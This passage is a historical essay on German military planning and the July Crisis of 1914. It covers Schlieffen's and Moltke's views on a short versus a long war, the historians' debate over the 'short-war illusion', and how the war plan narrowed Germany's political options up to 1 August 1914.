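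Schlieffen also thought a long war would be a disaster, but he concluded that Germany had to fight a short one. He explained why in an article in *Deutsche Revue* in 1909, three years after he retired. *War at the Present Day*, a press summary from May of that year held by Papers Past, reports that everyone attributed the article to him and that the Kaiser read it aloud to assembled officers on New Year's Day. Schlieffen argued that nations now depended on uninterrupted trade and industry, which war would halt and only a quick decision could restart. Ehlert and colleagues quote his view that no state could "pursue a strategy of attrition if maintaining millions requires billions". He believed that to win quickly, an army had to attack its enemy on two or three sides at once.

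This argument gave Germany a strong reason to want a short war but no reason to expect one. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) describes the dilemma behind it. In the eighteenth century, Frederick the Great survived against stronger enemies by avoiding battle, but this lengthened the war and exhausted Prussia's economy. Germany in Schlieffen's time also lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia.

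Officials in the Prussian War Ministry went further, assuming that modern economic life was so sensitive that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up, according to 1914-1918-online. The war of 1870–71 should have made them more cautious. The French lost their emperor and one of their main armies at Sedan in September 1870, but a new government raised fresh armies and fought on until late January 1871.

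Two leading German military writers, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, expected a long war. Goltz warned in 1883 that the next war would require mobilising the whole people. German officers therefore disagreed about whether the war would be short, but Schlieffen's pupils in the General Staff and the ministry that bought the army's supplies both assumed it would be.

### Moltke's forecast to the Kaiser

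By January 1905 the Kaiser had chosen Moltke as Schlieffen's eventual successor, but he learned from Bülow, the chancellor, that Moltke did not want the post. Moltke asked to explain himself in person, and he and the Kaiser talked for 45 minutes on the evening of 7 January. Moltke described the conversation in a letter to his wife later that month.

Moltke told the Kaiser that after more than thirty years of peace it was very difficult, perhaps impossible, to imagine a modern European war. Nobody could know, he said, whether one command could direct such enormous armies. He expected Germany to be fighting a nation in arms, and no single battle would decide the war. In Macmillan's English version of the letter, he foresaw "a long, weary struggle with a country that will not acknowledge defeat" until its people's whole strength was broken. He added that such a war would utterly exhaust the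 German people too, even if they won.

Moltke then criticised the war games that the General Staff held for the Kaiser each year. The Kaiser's side always won, and the games regularly ended with the capture of 500,000 or 600,000 enemy soldiers after a few days. Moltke said he could not run games like that, because a war game should include the friction and obstacles of real war. The Kaiser protested that he had not known the two sides were treated unequally, and they went on to discuss manoeuvres. In Moltke's account, the Kaiser never responded to the forecast of a long war, and Moltke did not return to it.

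Moltke is the only witness to this conversation, and his widow published the letter in 1922, when many officers were blaming him for losing the war. A letter showing his foresight was useful to his defenders. But the forecast fits decisions he later took in office, when he had no need to impress posterity. It also fits a letter of June 1904, in which he told his wife that he and Schlieffen hardly ever agreed.

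The Kaiser told Moltke that advisers had also proposed Goltz to lead the General Staff, but that he did not want him. Goltz, like Moltke, expected a long war. Either man would have brought doubts about a quick victory to the post, so the short-war plan survived even though some senior officers questioned it.

Moltke was less consistent in later years. In 1912 he told Schemua that he hoped to beat France in four to five weeks, but he had reason to sound confident to an ally who would have to hold off the Russians in the meantime. His statement of December 1911 that France could hardly fight on after losing the first great battles is harder to explain, because it was nearly the opposite of what he had told the Kaiser and he was setting out the basis of his own operations plan. Yet that same year he was counting on the Dutch "windpipe" in case the war was long. He seems to have thought a quick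 victory possible but too uncertain to rely on.

Moltke was still gloomy in July 1914. On the 29th he wrote to the chancellor that a general war would destroy the culture of almost all Europe for decades, and complained that Germany's military position was worsening by the day (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

### Shells, grain and the Dutch ports

Unlike Schlieffen, Moltke tried to get the army to build up long-term stocks. In late 1912 he asked the War Ministry for much more ammunition, arguing that Germany had to expect a long campaign with many hard battles. The ministry blocked the stockpiling because its officials expected the loser of the first battles to stop fighting. In 1914 the army had roughly a thousand shells for each field gun, and it was running short by the autumn.

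The ministry probably resisted as much because of its priorities as because of its forecast. War ministers had for years preferred a smaller army of high quality to a larger one. They spent their money on training, weapons and permanent cadres, and large reserves of shells would have left less for all three.

Moltke had even less control over a grain reserve. Germany imported part of its food and animal feed, as well as the Chilean saltpetre its factories used to make explosives. A British blockade could cut off these imports. The commission on economic mobilisation could only recommend a reserve, and Germany went to war without a national stock of grain.

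Moltke could leave the Netherlands out of the invasion without asking a ministry, because this required only a change in the deployment plan. He also had military reasons, but his wish for a trade outlet is the best evidence that he took a long war seriously, since he accepted the risks of the Liège coup to get it. The outlet was still not secure, because the British navy could stop goods on their way to Dutch ports.

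His demands for more soldiers are weaker evidence. From the end of 1912, influenced by Ludendorff, he pressed for a very large increase in the army. According to 1914-1918-online, his main reason was the growth of Russia's forces, but his expectation of a long war also played a part. More corps would have helped just as much in the opening attack on France, so a general who believed in a six-week campaign could have made the same demand, though he would have had little reason to build up stocks for a long war.

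### Was there a short-war illusion?

The American historian L. L. Farrar popularised the phrase "short-war illusion" with a 1973 book of that title, and presented the case again in *The short-war illusion* (Farrar, 1991), part of a collection on the outbreak of the war. According to this older thesis, Germany's leaders had learned from 1870 that railways and good organisation could bring rapid victory, and they paid too little attention to the Russo-Japanese and Balkan wars, which suggested otherwise. They could accept the risk of a European war because they expected it to end before it ruined the economy.

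The German military historian Stig Förster argued in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995) that the army leaders' belief in a short war was a myth. In his view, Moltke and his colleagues knew the war would be long and that Germany would therefore probably not win it. They still planned for a quick victory because no other plan offered any victory. Förster returned to the subject in English in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999).

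A remark Moltke made in the first days of the war supports Förster. On 5 August 1914 Count Lerchenfeld, Bavaria's representative in Berlin, reported Moltke's explanation of why the army had to go through Belgium. Moltke said that attacking France from German territory would have taken three months and given Russia such a large lead that Germany could no longer count on success on both fronts. He called the march through Belgium "the only way to victory". He was defending a decision already made, but he argued that the alternative was hopeless and did not claim that victory through Belgium was certain.

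The American historian Allan Mitchell (1998) questioned Förster's account in *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg*, a review of a book to which Förster had contributed. He objected that Förster could not satisfactorily explain why a man so pessimistic changed the plan without scrapping it, and then urged war whenever the political conditions looked favourable. Mitchell also noted that Förster himself had said a firm judgement must await further research.

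More recent writers have been less cautious. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) counts the belief in a short-war illusion among the myths that historians have overturned. The political scientist Keir Lieber goes further, arguing in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", seeking to dominate Europe and aware that the conflict would almost certainly be long and bloody. Moltke's letters and his choices about the Netherlands support part of this claim. But "German leaders" also included War Ministry officials who refused to stockpile because they expected the enemy to give up, and a chancellor whom the army had encouraged to hope for a quick victory. Lieber's denial that Germany had a bold plan for quick victory is also hard to reconcile with the deployment orders of 1914.

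The biography of Moltke in 1914-1918-online still uses the older language, calling the hope of a rapid victory an illusion that ended with the retreat from the Marne. If "illusion" means a confident expectation, it describes many officers and much of the public better than it describes Moltke.

Holger Herwig, a historian of the German army, called Schlieffen's plan a "high-risk operation born of hubris and bordering on recklessness" (quoted in Draper), in which one throw of the dice would decide the nation's fate. He returned to the question in 2002, asking in the title of an article whether the "short-war" illusion needed a new interpretation. His view of the plan as a gamble suggests an answer to Mitchell's objection. The planners could have known that the odds were poor and still taken the risk, particularly if they expected the odds to get worse. Moltke did expect this, because Russia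 was growing stronger.

### What the civilians heard

In his memorandum of December 1912, Moltke gave Bethmann Hollweg a more hopeful forecast than he had given the Kaiser in 1905, holding out the hope of a speedy decision against France. Mombauer quotes nothing from it about what would happen if that hope failed. From the quoted passages, a chancellor would have learned that the plan was the quickest way to win, but not that Moltke had once expected France to fight until its strength was gone.

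Bethmann Hollweg's later remarks fit this partial picture. In 1918 he recalled being assured that Germany could still fight without defeat, which was less than a promise of victory. Bülow claimed in his memoirs that Bethmann Hollweg told him in August 1914 to expect a war of three or at most four months. Bülow disliked his successor and wanted to make him look foolish, so his account may be unreliable, but the army had encouraged the chancellor to hope for a short war.

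The civilians had other warnings. Moltke the Elder had spoken in open parliament, and Goltz's book was well known. Officials at the Treasury and the Office of the Interior could hardly discuss a grain reserve without considering that the war might last beyond one harvest. The War Ministry usually followed the chancellor's wishes on armaments, so Bethmann Hollweg could have asked why it was refusing the stocks that the chief of the General Staff wanted, but there is no sign that he did.

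A frank forecast of the war's length would have mattered most for the decision to march through Belgium. In a war of six weeks, Britain could send only six divisions to France and its blockade would have little time to do damage, so Germany could accept British entry. In a war of several years, the blockade could cut off food and raw materials, and Britain would have time to raise a mass army. Jagow had objected that the march would bring Britain into the war. If Moltke had told him that the war would probably be long, Jagow would have had a military argument against the plan as well as a diplomatic one. Moltke could still have replied that Germany had no chance without going through Belgium.

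A frank forecast of a long war might not have kept Germany out of it. Bethmann Hollweg, like Moltke, feared that Russia would soon be too strong. Someone who believed that war was coming anyway could accept that it would be long and still prefer to fight in 1914 rather than 1917. The best time for such a forecast was before 5 July, before the chancellor and the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary their support and tied Germany to its ally's quarrel with Serbia. Moltke warned about the destruction of European culture more than three weeks later, and he combined the warning with a plea for haste.

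### Belief, self-interest or a gamble

Historians can explain the short-war plan as an honest mistake, as a product of the army's own interests, or as a gamble. Honest belief best explains Schlieffen's view, and it explains many of his pupils' views too. 1914-1918-online describes Schlieffen as convinced that Germany could defeat France within a few weeks, and in his 1909 argument he moved easily from what Germany needed to what it could achieve. Moltke shared some of this optimism. According to Mombauer, he thought that the quality of German soldiers could make up for their smaller numbers, and Draper adds that reports from the German attachés in Paris led him to underrate the French army.

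Self-interest is harder to prove as a motive. If the General Staff had admitted that it could not win a two-front war, it would have risked its prestige and given the diplomats a strong claim to take charge. The War Ministry saved money by assuming a short war. But no document shows Moltke or his officers choosing a forecast to protect their position, and a prediction of a long war could serve the army just as well. Moltke the Elder used one to help pass an army bill, and his nephew's expectation of a long war was part of his case for more men.

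The evidence favours the view that Moltke himself was gambling. Mombauer concludes that he knew the plan had only a slim chance of success and was still willing to risk war. This explains why he pressed for an early war and for the attack through Belgium, and why he wanted to keep Dutch trade open in case the attack failed. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning* likewise presents him as having learned from his uncle and thinking a short war improbable. In its account, the General Staff's planning debates all centred on how Germany could still win quickly in an age of people's wars.

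Expecting a long war, Moltke could have told the government that Germany had no good military answer to a war against France and Russia, and that its diplomats had to prevent one. Instead, he told the chancellor that Germany's position was getting worse and used this to argue for a larger army and an earlier war. He had come to think war inevitable, so he saw little to gain from telling the civilians that peace was Germany's better chance.

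## Which political options the timetable closed in the July Crisis

Between Germany's promise of support to Austria-Hungary on 5–6 July and its alert on 31 July, German leaders considered or tried five ways of avoiding a war with Russia, France and Britain together. Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia alone, or stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Germany could mobilise and wait, fight only Russia, or at least keep Britain out. The war plan ruled out waiting after mobilisation and left no practical way to fight only Russia. It had little to do with the failure to confine the war to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The attempts to stop Austria-Hungary at Belgrade and to keep Britain out failed for mixed reasons.

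The order of events matters because decisions in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg were often only hours apart. Bernhard W. von Bülow's *Die Krisis* (1922) contains a day-by-day table that cites the published German documents by number. Bülow was a diplomat and a nephew of the former chancellor, and his wording favours Germany, but the document numbers make his entries easy to check.

The main source for the chancellor's private thinking is the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, which Jarausch (2012) used in *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969. Historians have since questioned whether the July entries survive in their original form. Riezler took no notes at the height of the crisis and wrote up those days in mid-August.

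### A local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia

On 5 July the Kaiser discussed Austria-Hungary's request for support with Bethmann Hollweg and the available generals, who did not include Moltke. Erich von Falkenhayn, the war minister, wrote to Moltke that he doubted the Austrians meant their strong language and that the chancellor seemed to doubt it too. Hans von Plessen, the Kaiser's adjutant general, noted the prevailing opinion that a move against Serbia should come "the sooner the better" and that Russia would not intervene. The next day Bethmann Hollweg told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Count Szögyény, that Vienna could count on German support whatever it decided.

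According to Jarausch, the chancellor preferred a quick Austrian victory over Serbia, which might split the Entente, the loose grouping of France, Russia and Britain. He was prepared to accept a continental war against Russia and France, but not a world war that included Britain. But within days of giving the promise, he told Riezler that an attack on Serbia could "lead to world war".

A local war required Austria-Hungary to act fast and Russia to stand aside, but nothing of the German army. On 17 July Waldersee, who was standing in for Moltke, told Jagow that everything was ready. The General Staff had only one plan and did not need to adapt it to a quarrel in the Balkans.

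Austria-Hungary could not act fast. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed war until mid-July. The government also wanted to bring in the Hungarian harvest and to wait until the French president, Raymond Poincaré, finished his visit to St Petersburg. "They seem to need an eternity to mobilize," Riezler wrote on 11 July. On 26 July the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, told the German ambassador, Heinrich von Tschirschky, that the invasion could not begin until 12 August. That was more than six weeks after the murders, and the initial shock in Europe would have faded by then.

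On 24 and 25 July, Russia's ministers decided to support Serbia, approved in principle the mobilisation of thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary, and began secret preparations in the districts facing Germany. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate between historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg argues that these measures greatly raised the danger of a general war and that the Russians knew it, since they tried to hide the preparations. He thinks the German government kept trying to confine the war to Serbia because it believed the Russians were bluffing.

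German diplomats also passed up chances to settle the quarrel. On 27 July they rejected Sir Edward Grey's proposal for a conference of ambassadors. They forwarded another British proposal to Vienna, but Szögyény reported that Jagow had privately distanced the German government from such suggestions, a warning the younger Bülow calls "alleged". Berchtold had already asked Emperor Franz Joseph to sign a declaration of war, partly because he feared mediation, as Rauchensteiner shows in *The First World War*. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, although no timetable required it to do so that day and its army could not invade for another two weeks.

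A local war was no longer possible by 29 July, when Russia ordered partial mobilisation. Dale Copeland, who replied to Trachtenberg, argues that German leaders never wanted a local war and preferred a continental one. The chancellor's impatience with Austrian delays is hard to reconcile with this view, because delay made Russian intervention more likely. But he had promised Austria support knowing that a larger war could follow, and until 29 July he did little to prevent one.

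### Moltke's memorandum of 29 July

Moltke returned to Berlin from the spa of Karlsbad on 25 July. On the 29th he sent Bethmann Hollweg a paper headed "An appraisal of the political situation". (Trachtenberg dates it to the 28th, which may be when Moltke drafted it.)

Moltke began by defending Austria-Hungary. He wrote that it had met more than five years of Serbian provocation with a patience that came close to weakness, and that its punishment of Serbia was a private matter that only Russia's interference had made dangerous. Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight corps against Serbia, whereas Russia was preparing to mobilise twelve in the districts of Kiev, Odessa and Moscow, and was taking similar steps along the German border.

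He then set out how the war would spread. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would face a much stronger Russian force as well as the Serbian army, so it would have to mobilise the other half of its troops. A clash with Russia would then be inevitable, and the alliance would oblige Germany to mobilise too. Russia would then mobilise its remaining districts and claim that Germany was attacking it, which would bring in France. He believed that only a "last-minute miracle" could now prevent a general war.

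Moltke thought Russia was cleverly preparing for war while insisting that it had not yet mobilised, so that its armies would be ready to advance a few days after the order to mobilise. France also seemed to be preparing. Because every day of waiting made Germany's military position worse, he asked the chancellor to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war with Germany.

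The paper was a soldier's forecast of what governments would do. It did not openly ask for mobilisation, and it mentioned neither Belgium nor Liège. The events it predicted were less certain than it implied. The first, the Austrian march into Serbia, was still two weeks away, and Germany could try to prevent it. A clash between a fully mobilised Austria-Hungary and Russia was not inevitable either. Both had kept extra troops near their common frontier in the winter of 1912–13 and had sent them home without fighting. Moltke also overstated Germany's obligations to its ally. The treaty of 1879 required Germany to fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, but not if Austria-Hungary mobilised.

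His worry about Russian preparations had better grounds. Trumpener (1976), in *War Premeditated?*, reconstructed what German army intelligence knew that week. It sent agents into Russia and France, and from 26 July a special board at the General Staff evaluated their reports. The board made mistakes, such as assuming on the 27th that Russia had already ordered mobilisation in Kiev and Odessa. But by the morning of the 30th an agent back from Warsaw had reported seeing many troop trains heading from Kiev to the Austrian border. Trumpener concluded that this knowledge made the generals' demands for countermeasures "perhaps a bit more understandable".

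On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg warned Russia and France against further military measures. The documents show that the German ambassadors delivered the warnings in Paris that afternoon and in St Petersburg between six and seven in the evening. This was earlier than in Jarausch's account, in which the generals forced Bethmann Hollweg to issue them late that night. He told Russia that further mobilisation would compel Germany to mobilise as well. Russian generals already wanted a general mobilisation, because a partial one would disrupt their railway plans. The warning helped their case, since it suggested that Germany might mobilise even against a partial one. The generals had an order for general mobilisation ready that night, but the Tsar cut it back to a partial one at about eleven o'clock.

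### The "halt in Belgrade"

The Kaiser proposed the most promising compromise. On the morning of 28 July he read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and wrote to Jagow that no reason for war remained. He suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade, just across the river from their own territory, and hold it until Serbia carried out its promises. The same day, Plessen told Moltke that Austria-Hungary no longer had grounds for war.

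The "Halt in Belgrade" proposal required Austria-Hungary to take Belgrade quickly and stop there, and Russia to tolerate the occupation while the powers negotiated. It did not require the German army to move, and if it worked, Moltke's timetable would never be used.

Bethmann Hollweg passed the idea to Vienna only that night, after Austria-Hungary had declared war. He told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back, and added that responsibility for any wider war had to fall on Russia. Jarausch describes the proposal as either a peaceful alternative or an alibi in case everything failed. If Bethmann Hollweg had mainly wanted peace, he would have worded it more strongly.

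On 29 July Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg learned of the Russian partial mobilisation, and Grey told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would probably not stay out of a war between the continental powers. Grey also put forward his own version of the proposal that Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade, and thought he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary. The younger Bülow lists five German appeals to Vienna that night. In one of them, sent at about three in the morning, Bethmann Hollweg refused to let Vienna drag Germany "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war.

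The Austrians did not give way, partly because of their own military timetable. Conrad planned to invade Serbia mainly from the west, not to seize Belgrade, and his troops were not ready to do either. Franz Joseph told Berchtold that the deployment and the war against Serbia should go ahead as arranged, according to Rauchensteiner's history. On 31 July Vienna accepted mediation in principle, but only if its operations against Serbia continued.

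Moltke made it easier for Austria-Hungary to refuse. On the morning of 30 July he was still cautious, and told an Austrian liaison officer that Austria-Hungary should wait for a Russian attack rather than declare war on Russia. He said that Russia often mobilised and demobilised, but that a German mobilisation would certainly lead to war. At one o'clock he pressed Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg for military measures, but the chancellor still hoped for a peaceful settlement. Later that afternoon, according to *july 30th 1914* (2014), a daily chronicle of the war, Moltke learned that Conrad was sending his Second Army against Serbia, which left only 25 divisions in Galicia, the Austrian province that faced Russia.

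The news threatened the whole German plan, which relied on the Austro-Hungarian army to hold the Russians. Moltke told the Austrian military attaché that the position would be critical unless Austria-Hungary mobilised against Russia at once. According to the attaché's report to Vienna, Moltke also advised rejecting Britain's latest attempt to keep the peace and promised Germany's unconditional support. That evening he telegraphed Conrad directly, telling him to stand firm and mobilise against Russia immediately, and added, "Germany will mobilise." Rickard (2007), in *30 July 1914*, describes these messages as confirming "unreserved" support, but Moltke was also using them to tell his ally what to do.

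Moltke had no authority to promise German mobilisation. Only the Kaiser could order it, and the chancellor had refused to agree to it that day. In his messages, Moltke also asked for a full Austrian mobilisation, which contradicted his own memorandum, where he had said this would make a clash with Russia inevitable.

Conrad showed the telegram to Berchtold on the morning of 31 July. The German chancellor had been urging Berchtold to accept mediation, and Berchtold asked, "Who rules: Moltke or Bethmann?" By Conrad's account, Berchtold then told the others present that he had feared Germany was backing down, but that its highest military authority had now reassured him. They agreed to ask Franz Joseph for general mobilisation, and the order went out around midday.

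Conrad recorded the remark in his memoirs, and he had an interest in showing that Berlin had urged him on. But according to the same memoirs, Franz Joseph had agreed the day before to mobilise the rest of the army, with 4 August as the first day, so Moltke's messages probably did not cause the Austrian mobilisation. They did assure the Austrians that they could ignore the chancellor without losing German support, just when the threat of losing it was his only means of pressure.

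The General Staff also affected the chancellor's messages. On the evening of 30 July Bethmann Hollweg again told Tschirschky to press the British proposal on Vienna, but he suspended the instruction before midnight. In an unsent draft explanation, he said the General Staff had just informed him that the preparations of Germany's neighbours made a quick decision necessary. A milder telegram followed, asking Vienna for an early decision on a proposal from King George V. The younger Bülow's table lists the instruction but not its suspension, which makes the German effort for peace look steadier than it was.

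Several governments contributed to the failure of the Belgrade compromise, Austria-Hungary most of all. Russia's position is harder to judge. On 27 July its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, talked of building "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, but he also told his ambassador in Paris that he would reject any advice to be moderate. On 31 July he offered to wait if the Austrians halted their advance and let the great powers examine their demands. By then Russia had ordered general mobilisation, and Germany could accept the offer only if it could leave a mobilised Russian army alone while diplomats talked.

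### Mobilising and waiting

Russia, Austria-Hungary and France could all keep large armies under arms while they negotiated. On 31 July the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that it was technically impossible to stop his mobilisation, but that his troops would not act provocatively while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. He could keep this promise because Russian reservists would take weeks to reach their armies, which were to gather behind the frontier, and the plan did not require an attack in the first days. Austria-Hungary told the British ambassador in Vienna that its own mobilisation had no aggressive purpose. France had pulled its covering troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July.

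Germany's plan did not allow its army to halt on the frontier. The army had to win in France before Russia was ready, and a halt would use up the time it needed. If Germany waited until Russia had finished mobilising, it would have to divide its army between two fronts, and Trachtenberg notes that a decisive attack in the west would then be impossible. Russia lost much less by waiting, because each day brought it more troops.

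The Kaiser could not sign a mobilisation order as a warning and then wait to see how Russia responded. This problem dated from Schlieffen's decision to attack France first, but the planned surprise attack on Liège made it much worse, because it removed the two weeks of assembly in which the government could still have negotiated. Troops also had to seize Luxembourg's railways on the first day of mobilisation.

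The historian Gerhard Ritter claimed that Bethmann Hollweg learned of the Liège coup only on about 31 July. Moltke had a reason to keep it from him, since the attack depended on surprise and each person who knew of it increased the risk of a leak. If Ritter was right, then for most of the crisis the chancellor did not know about the deadline and so could not warn the Kaiser or the Austrians.

Knowing of the coup earlier might not have changed the chancellor's policy, however. He already believed that Germany could not negotiate for long after Russia mobilised. According to Riezler, he said on 23 July that Germany would in that case "have to strike immediately" to have any hope of victory. Four days later Riezler noted the chancellor's fear that Britain and France might support Russia without believing that "for us mobilization means war". The Foreign Office had also held a sealed draft of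 the demand to Belgium since 26 July. The army had hidden the date of the attack from the chancellor, but he understood that one would follow.

Bethmann Hollweg did not make it equally clear to everyone that German mobilisation meant war. On 31 July he told the German ambassador in Paris that mobilisation would inevitably mean war, but his demand to Russia the same day did not say so. *The July Crisis*, which reprints part of the German government's own wartime account, gives the demand as a warning that Germany would mobilise unless Russia stopped its measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. When the German ambassador in St Petersburg delivered it at midnight, Sazonov asked whether this meant war. The ambassador said no, but that they were extremely close to it. A Russian who took the words literally could suppose that Germany would mobilise and wait, as Russia intended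 to.

The only choice left to Bethmann Hollweg was to delay mobilisation. On 29 July he held off the generals by arguing that Britain would stay out only if Russia mobilised first, and a meeting with the Kaiser in Potsdam that evening ended without a decision. On the 30th he told the Prussian ministers that Germany had lost control and "the landslide has begun", though he had not given up hope. He agreed only to defensive measures, but when the generals demanded a deadline for deciding on mobilisation, he set it for noon on the 31st.

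He set that deadline before Berlin knew that the Tsar had approved general mobilisation at about four that afternoon, so the generals would have pressed for a decision on 31 July even without the Russian order. They might not have won, because the chancellor still wanted Russia to appear as the aggressor and the Kaiser had taken up the Belgrade plan only two days earlier. Confirmation of the order arrived from St Petersburg on the morning of the 31st and ended the argument. The Kaiser declared the state of imminent danger of war at one o'clock, and German mobilisation was to follow unless Russia backed down.

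Years earlier, the General Staff had ruled out mobilising and then waiting by building an immediate attack into its war plan. Russia's general mobilisation then made it very hard for Germany to keep delaying its own. Bethmann Hollweg could have answered Sazonov's last offer and asked the Kaiser for another day, but he now accepted Moltke's reasoning. That afternoon he asked Vienna to join operations against Russia at once.

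### War with Russia alone

If Russia would not give way, Germany could in theory fight it without attacking France. That required the eastern deployment plan, which Moltke had let lapse in 1913, and some assurance that France would not attack once the German corps had gone east.

Germany was just starting to improve the railways that would have made such a change of front easier. On 4 June 1914 the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, Count Lerchenfeld, reported a talk in which Bethmann Hollweg had brought up the General Staff's latest demands. Dirr (1925) printed the report in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. The staff wanted new lines to both frontiers and across the country, so that any corps could move quickly between west and east. The estimated cost was 700 million marks, and Prussia had begun building without waiting for parliament. So the chancellor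 knew eight weeks before the war that the army could not yet shift its forces as freely as it wished, though he may not have known that it no longer had a timetable for sending most of them east.

Another obstacle was that France was very unlikely to stay neutral in a German war against Russia, even if Germany had been ready to respect its neutrality. France was allied with Russia, and on the night of 29–30 July the French prime minister, René Viviani, assured Russia of French solidarity. General Édouard de Castelnau, one of France's most senior officers, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity.

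Germany was not ready to respect French neutrality. On 31 July Bethmann Hollweg gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral in a Russo-German war. If France said yes, his ambassador had secret instructions to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun, which Germany would occupy and return after the war. No French government could have handed over two of its main border fortresses while its ally was at war. The demand makes sense only in light of the war plan, because the German army could not safely turn east on a French promise alone.

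France's loyalty to Russia made a war against Russia alone improbable, and Germany could not have chosen one even if France had held back. Moltke had dropped the plan for an eastern deployment in 1913, sixteen months before the crisis came to a head, so the Kaiser's attempt on 1 August 1914 to turn the army east came too late. If France had promised neutrality, the German ambassador in Paris would have demanded the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee, and Germany would probably have attacked France anyway. He never had to present the demand because France made no such promise.

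### British neutrality

British neutrality was the option Bethmann Hollweg cared about most. Years later he said that only a rapprochement with Britain could have prevented the war. Neutrality also mattered to him because a British blockade would do great harm in a long war. According to Lerchenfeld's June report, he doubted that armies of millions would finish a war as fast as in 1870, and wondered how a country could feed its people until it ended. In *Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) quotes him as expecting "a brief storm", so his views may have changed or depended on his audience.

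Reports about Britain's intentions conflicted. Albert Ballin, a Hamburg shipping magnate, met Grey and Lord Haldane on 23 July and came away thinking that Britain would fight only if Germany meant to absorb France. Lichnowsky's reports were more worrying. A senior British official told him on 27 July that Britain would not stay neutral in a war. The next day the British ambassador in Paris told his Austro-Hungarian colleague that Britain would be neutral at first.

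Late on the evening of 29 July Bethmann Hollweg made his offer to Goschen. If Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe, even after a victory. He did not extend this promise to the French colonies, and he promised to respect Dutch neutrality but not Belgian. He also hoped that British neutrality now would lead to a general neutrality agreement later. A draft of the offer had included a naval agreement, which the British had wanted for years, but the Kaiser insisted on removing it.

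The chancellor's offer addressed the fear Ballin had described, that Germany would destroy France as a great power. But it also revealed to the British which country the German army expected to cross. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, called the proposals "astounding" and thought they discredited the man who made them. Jagow admitted to Goschen the next morning that the chancellor would not have spoken as he did if Lichnowsky's report of Grey's warning had arrived a few hours earlier. Grey rejected the offer on 30 July.

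On the evening of the chancellor's conversation with Goschen, the Foreign Office sent the demand for free passage to its minister in Brussels in a sealed envelope. The chancellor was therefore trying to secure British neutrality while his officials prepared for the step most likely to end it. He could not offer Britain more while the army had no other plan.

Britain then asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality, and France said yes. On 31 July Jagow told Goschen that he would have to consult the Kaiser and the chancellor, but that any reply "could not but disclose" part of the plan of campaign. By refusing to answer, Jagow more or less told the British that Germany would not respect Belgian neutrality. *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, by Karl Helfferich, a German banker and later vice-chancellor, quotes this reply from the British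 diplomatic papers. The book defended the German case, which Jagow's reply badly damaged.

On 1 August Lichnowsky asked whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany promised to respect Belgium, and even suggested that Germany might guarantee France and its colonies. Grey refused to commit himself and said that Britain had to keep its hands free. Helfferich took this as proof that Belgium was only a pretext for British intervention. Grey's refusal does show that sparing Belgium would not have guaranteed British neutrality, because he also cared about France's survival as a great power.

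The British government was not yet committed to fighting for France. On 31 July the cabinet declined to promise the French any help, and Grey told Lichnowsky that British policy would depend largely on the views of the public, who felt strongly about Belgium. A German promise to respect Belgian neutrality would have strengthened the ministers who wanted to stay out, and might have kept Britain neutral for some days or weeks. Jagow could not give one on 31 July, because the army was to enter Belgium on the third day of mobilisation.

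## The Kaiser's attempt to turn the army east on 1 August

For a few hours on 1 August 1914, the Kaiser believed that Germany would have to fight only Russia. He wanted to send the whole army east, and Moltke told him this was impossible. This was the only time in the July Crisis that the Kaiser, as commander-in-chief, tried to change the direction of the deployment, so it is the best test of how far the plan limited him.

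The fullest account of the quarrel is Moltke's, in *Erinnerungen* (1922). He wrote it for his wife in November 1914, after the Kaiser had replaced him. He was ill, had no notes, and warned that some dates might be wrong. He dated the news of Russia's general mobilisation to 28 or 29 July, at least two days too early. His widow published the account to defend his reputation. The outline of the quarrel was already public, because a newspaper had printed a version of it in 1921 as *1914 Recalled*.

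The telegrams that the Kaiser, Bethmann Hollweg and Jagow sent that evening are the best check on Moltke's account. The German Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) printed them in *Die Deutschen Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch 1914* (1921). They show what these men decided and roughly when, but not what they said to one another.

### From the mobilisation order to midnight

Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, sent the telegram that prompted the Kaiser's attempt before noon. Sir Edward Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, had told him that Grey hoped to make a proposal that afternoon that could prevent the catastrophe. To Lichnowsky, Tyrrell's hints "seemed" to mean that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and guarantee that France did nothing. Grey then telephoned to ask whether Germany would leave France alone if France stayed neutral in a war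 between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky said yes on his own responsibility.

The telegram reached the Foreign Office between four and five o'clock, but officials still had to decipher it. At five the Kaiser ordered mobilisation. *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, on German History in Documents and Images, shows that the chancellor also signed the order and that it made 2 August the first day of mobilisation. Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would not have signed if the telegram had come half an hour earlier. It had already arrived when he signed, but apparently nobody at the palace had read it.

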